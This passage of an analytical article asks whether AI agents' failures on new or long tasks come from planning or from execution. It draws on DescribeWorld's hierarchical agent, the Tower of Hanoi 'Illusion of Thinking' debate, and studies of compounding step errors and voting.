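Weir and colleagues tested such combinations by removing certain tasks from the training data:

- **Unseen subtasks.** The agent never practised placing iron flooring, erecting a pig shrine or building a diamond house, but it practised other things made of the same materials and other structures of the same types.
- **Unseen uses.** The agent practised a subtask in one setting only. For example, it built diamond houses, but never on a particular terrain or as part of a longer task.
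- **An unseen destination.** Water appeared in training as something to avoid or walk on, but never as a place to build on or cover.
- **Longer tasks.** The test tasks were the 10 percent that took the oracle the most steps.

The table gives completion rates in percent and the error shares from the top-down rule in percentage points.

| What is unfamiliar | Own texts | Gold descriptions | Gold instructions | Describer's share | Instructor's share | Executor's share |
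|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask | 0.4 | 8.0 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 84.4 |
| Use | 5.9 | 11.8 | 48.6 | 5.9 | 36.8 | 51.4 |
| Destination | 3.7 | 2.8 | 35.3 | −0.9 | 32.5 | 64.7 |
| Length | 57.9 | 60.9 | 96.6 | 3.0 | 35.7 | 3.4 |

Weir and colleagues conclude that models can accomplish systematically new tasks "provided the correct decision is made at a higher level of abstraction", and they repeat this in a shorter 2023 version of the paper. This does sometimes happen. Gold instructions raise the completion rate from 11.8 to 48.6 percent for unseen uses and from 2.8 to 35.3 percent for the unseen destination, far more than the variation between training runs. But in three of the four tests, the executor still fails more than half the time when every decision above it is correct.

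The claim holds best for longer tasks, where the executor receives familiar instructions and has to follow more of them. It is weakest for unseen subtasks, where the instruction is new. So the executor copes well with a new task if the task breaks down into instructions it has practised, which is useful but much less than a general ability to carry out new instructions.

The instructor's small share of the error on unseen subtasks does not show that it is competent either. Its last instruction, which usually names the new subtask, was right only 16.5 percent of the time. In one episode that called for a diamond house, the agent gathered everything it needed, but the instructor then ordered a diamond shrine, which had appeared in training. Correcting the instructor helps little here because the executor usually fails at the next stage.

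#### Inside the averages

The 35.3 percent for the unseen destination combines two very different results. With gold instructions, the executor completed 55.1 percent of the tasks that involved building on water but only 3.1 percent of those that involved covering it.

This need not mean that the executor is worse at covering than at building. Building takes one successful placement, while covering takes one for every water cell. In one of the oracle's runs, covering the water took seven placements. If each succeeds 55 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the episode, the completion rate is

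$$0.55^7 \approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percent, even lower than the measured 3.1. The calculation is rough, since the number of water cells varies between maps and the oracle can repeat an instruction after a failed placement. Counting the covered cells in the failed episodes would show whether the executor managed most of the water or none of it.

The results for longer tasks are misleading in a different way, because they mostly reflect the mix of tasks rather than their length. With gold descriptions, the agent completed 60.9 percent of the longer tasks, compared with 82.1 percent of the random selection. Tasks that involve covering a terrain make up 48 percent of the longer tasks but only 11 percent of the random selection, and the instructor is bad at them at any length. If the agent did as well in each category as it does on the random selection, it would complete about 64 percent of the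 longer tasks. The mix of tasks therefore explains about 18 points of the 21-point gap, which leaves about three for length.

#### Subtasks the agent never mastered

A low score on unseen uses can also come from a skill that was weak to begin with. Weir and colleagues found that the agent did not reliably complete some of the isolated subtasks even in the form it had practised. They suspect these subtasks were too rare in the training data for the agent to master. The executor did well on new uses of iron flooring and goldware, so roads and diamond houses probably account for most of the failures.

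Suppose the executor builds a diamond house in 50 percent of the plain tasks it trained on and in 48 percent of the new uses. It would have transferred nearly all of its skill, although the 48 percent alone looks like a failure to generalize. Dividing the success rate on new uses by the rate on the trained tasks separates poor generalization from weak skill. Here the ratio is 0.96, so the remedy is more practice rather than a different architecture.

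Withholding all the other tasks that use diamond houses makes this problem more likely, because it also removes most of the agent's practice at building them. A fairer test would repeat the plain task until the agent had built as many diamond houses as an agent trained on all the tasks.

### Faults that belong to no single level

The two lower levels share a text encoder that is trained only on the instructor's errors, though the executor also uses it to read instructions. If the encoder represents "pig shrine" almost the same way as "iron shrine", the instructor may write the wrong instruction, and the executor may misread a correct one.

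Testing with gold instructions cannot reveal such a fault, because the executor reads them through the same encoder. The subtraction rule would attribute the failure to the executor, although retraining the instructor might fix it. Retraining the instructor could also harm the executor, even if the executor's own layers stay the same.

But shared encoders probably do not explain most of the failures on unfamiliar tasks. The describer has its own encoders and was trained separately, yet it never stated a goal correctly when the destination was water. In 49 percent of these cases, the destination was the only thing it got wrong. All three levels lacked the same examples in training, which is a simpler reason for them to fail together. Training a version with separate encoders on the same data would show how much sharing encoders adds to the failures.

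#### Where the designers draw the line

Whether the executor is competent also depends on how much an instruction leaves to it. "Build diamond house" leaves the executor to find the two actions. If DescribeWorld's instructions had been "press use-3, then use-5", the executor would probably have passed the test on unseen subtasks easily. The instructor would then have been responsible for the rule for combining structures and materials, and most of the executor's 84.4 points would have been attributed to the instructor.

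The line between the levels can also move the other way. In the version of the agent without an instructor, the executor has to work out for itself when it has covered enough terrain. With gold descriptions, this version completed 63.3 percent of the longer covering tasks, while the full agent completed 42.9 percent. Nearly all of the full agent's failures on these tasks count as the instructor's, but the simpler version has no instructor, so its failures can only count as the executor's.

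A diagnosis by level is still not arbitrary, because once the designers have fixed the form of the instructions, whether the executor can follow them is a matter of fact. But a claim about competence has to specify that form. There is good evidence that the executor can carry out familiar one-subtask instructions, but the claim that it "can build" is too vague to test.

#### Single steps and whole tasks

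An executor may also be good at single steps but bad at sequences, like the mobile robot that succeeded at 80 percent of single skills but only 19 percent of whole episodes. DescribeWorld's executor does not have this problem with familiar instructions. For a task with 16 instructions, a completion rate of 96.6 percent corresponds to about 99.8 percent per instruction if errors are independent. The oracle raises the completion rate by repeating instructions, so the executor may be less reliable on a first attempt.

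### Language models that receive the plan

Many current agents have no separate levels. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), one frontier model both plans and controls a robot. Adding a separate call to split the task into subtasks first took longer and did not improve results. But the plan still came from a model rather than an oracle, so this does not show whether planning or acting limits the robot. Researchers can test this by supplying a correct plan and measuring how well the model carries it out.

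*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Reasoning models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to near zero at around eight disks or slightly more. Putting the algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. By the subtraction rule, nearly all the failures would be due to execution.

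Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a line must swap sides. That result is weaker evidence about execution, because the algorithm they supplied was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to find the solution.

#### Knowing the algorithm and writing out the moves

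In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the models knew the solution but stopped writing because the list of moves was so long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. The trials were too few to give reliable rates, and the models may have remembered such a well-known program, but those that wrote it did not lack the algorithm.

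But length limits do not explain the failures well. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the models ran out of space. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

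They also repeated a third puzzle, about crossing a river in a small boat. Some of the original versions had no solution, so failures on those versions were not evidence about the models' competence. On solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with up to 100 pairs of passengers.

#### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning. The model has a dictionary that gives a number for each word. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If it succeeds at each step with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

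$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99 percent accuracy per step would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but when it had to answer without written reasoning, its chance of a flawless run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per step, so its accuracy must have dropped during the run.

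To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible. The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models could reason before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

This is good evidence of a performance failure. The models could look up and add numbers, and they kept doing so when conditions improved. Someone who scored only whole runs might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

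Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432. These models are old, and the task is much simpler than most real work, so the figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

#### A collapse without a loss of ability

A sudden drop in accuracy can look like a point beyond which a model no longer understands the task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation. They suppose that small errors in the model's attention (the mechanism that selects which parts of the text to use) add up over a long task, and that the output is wrong once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions $q$ in which errors can push the output. For $q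 = 2$ and a task of length $c$, it reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}.$$

If accuracy is 50 percent at some task length, this formula gives 94 percent at half that length and 16 percent at twice the length. Independent errors at a constant rate would give 71 and 25 percent. The formula produces a much sharper drop, although the model is the same on short and long tasks.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight kinds of task and three models, including a Tower of Hanoi test with a simple algorithm in the prompt. But a good fit does not prove the mechanism, since other falling curves with two adjustable numbers might fit as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only when the prompt prescribed a procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that without a prescribed procedure, the model uses different methods for numbers of different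 lengths.

Changing the task's format gives more direct evidence. When prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt. Flash could evidently multiply but had trouble keeping track of the digits.

#### A few steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Newer methods have surpassed the scores of early 2025. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system splits the puzzle into single moves and has several model calls vote on each one.

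Voting works if errors are occasional. If each call is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if each call is independently wrong 60 percent of the time and the wrong calls all give the same answer, the majority is wrong 64.8 percent of the time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this second kind in Checkers Jumping, this time with the optimal strategy in the prompt. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates in percent.

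| Pieces of each colour | Single moves | Single moves with voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, the model nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces of each colour but never with 15, so length was not the main problem. The errors were concentrated on a few positions that the model consistently got wrong. The puzzle with 15 pieces takes 255 moves. A model that always fails at one of them and never at the others has a step accuracy of 99.6 percent and a completion rate of zero. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across moves, it would succeed about 37 percent of the time.

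The model's repeated failures on those positions were partly due to the test presenting moves in isolation, so they are not enough to show that it lacked the skill. In the last column, whenever the votes disagreed, the same model wrote out eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the previous one. Combining these longer sequences usually gave the right move, so the model could handle the hard positions when it wrote out where a move would lead.

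Different models had trouble with largely different positions. An executor's high average accuracy on single instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that it can complete a task. Replacing it with another model of equal accuracy may also change which tasks fail.

#### Long tasks for current models

A test that supplies the plan can only reveal problems with execution. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that agents often fail at long tasks because they choose whatever looks best at each step and commit too early. Looking even one step ahead avoids some traps that no amount of care with single steps would. This is compatible with the puzzle results, since an agent can be bad at both planning and execution, and supplying the plan removes only the planning problem.

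Much stronger models still have trouble with long tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated three-dimensional worlds in which one event has to trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on one type of task fell to about a fifth of its short-task level when the sequence had 13 steps. The score fell much less when the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the drop cannot be due to the model alone.

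Limited memory can also cause failures. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations. A strong model solved most single questions but only 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, while a scripted oracle solved 13 of them. Investigations with 12 to 20 stages were harder still. In these longer investigations, the agent can see only about the last stage and a half of its history, has a small notebook, and must answer late questions about early facts it can no longer measure. A wrong answer could mean the agent misunderstood the early result or failed to write it down. Giving it the full history on the same investigations would help show which.
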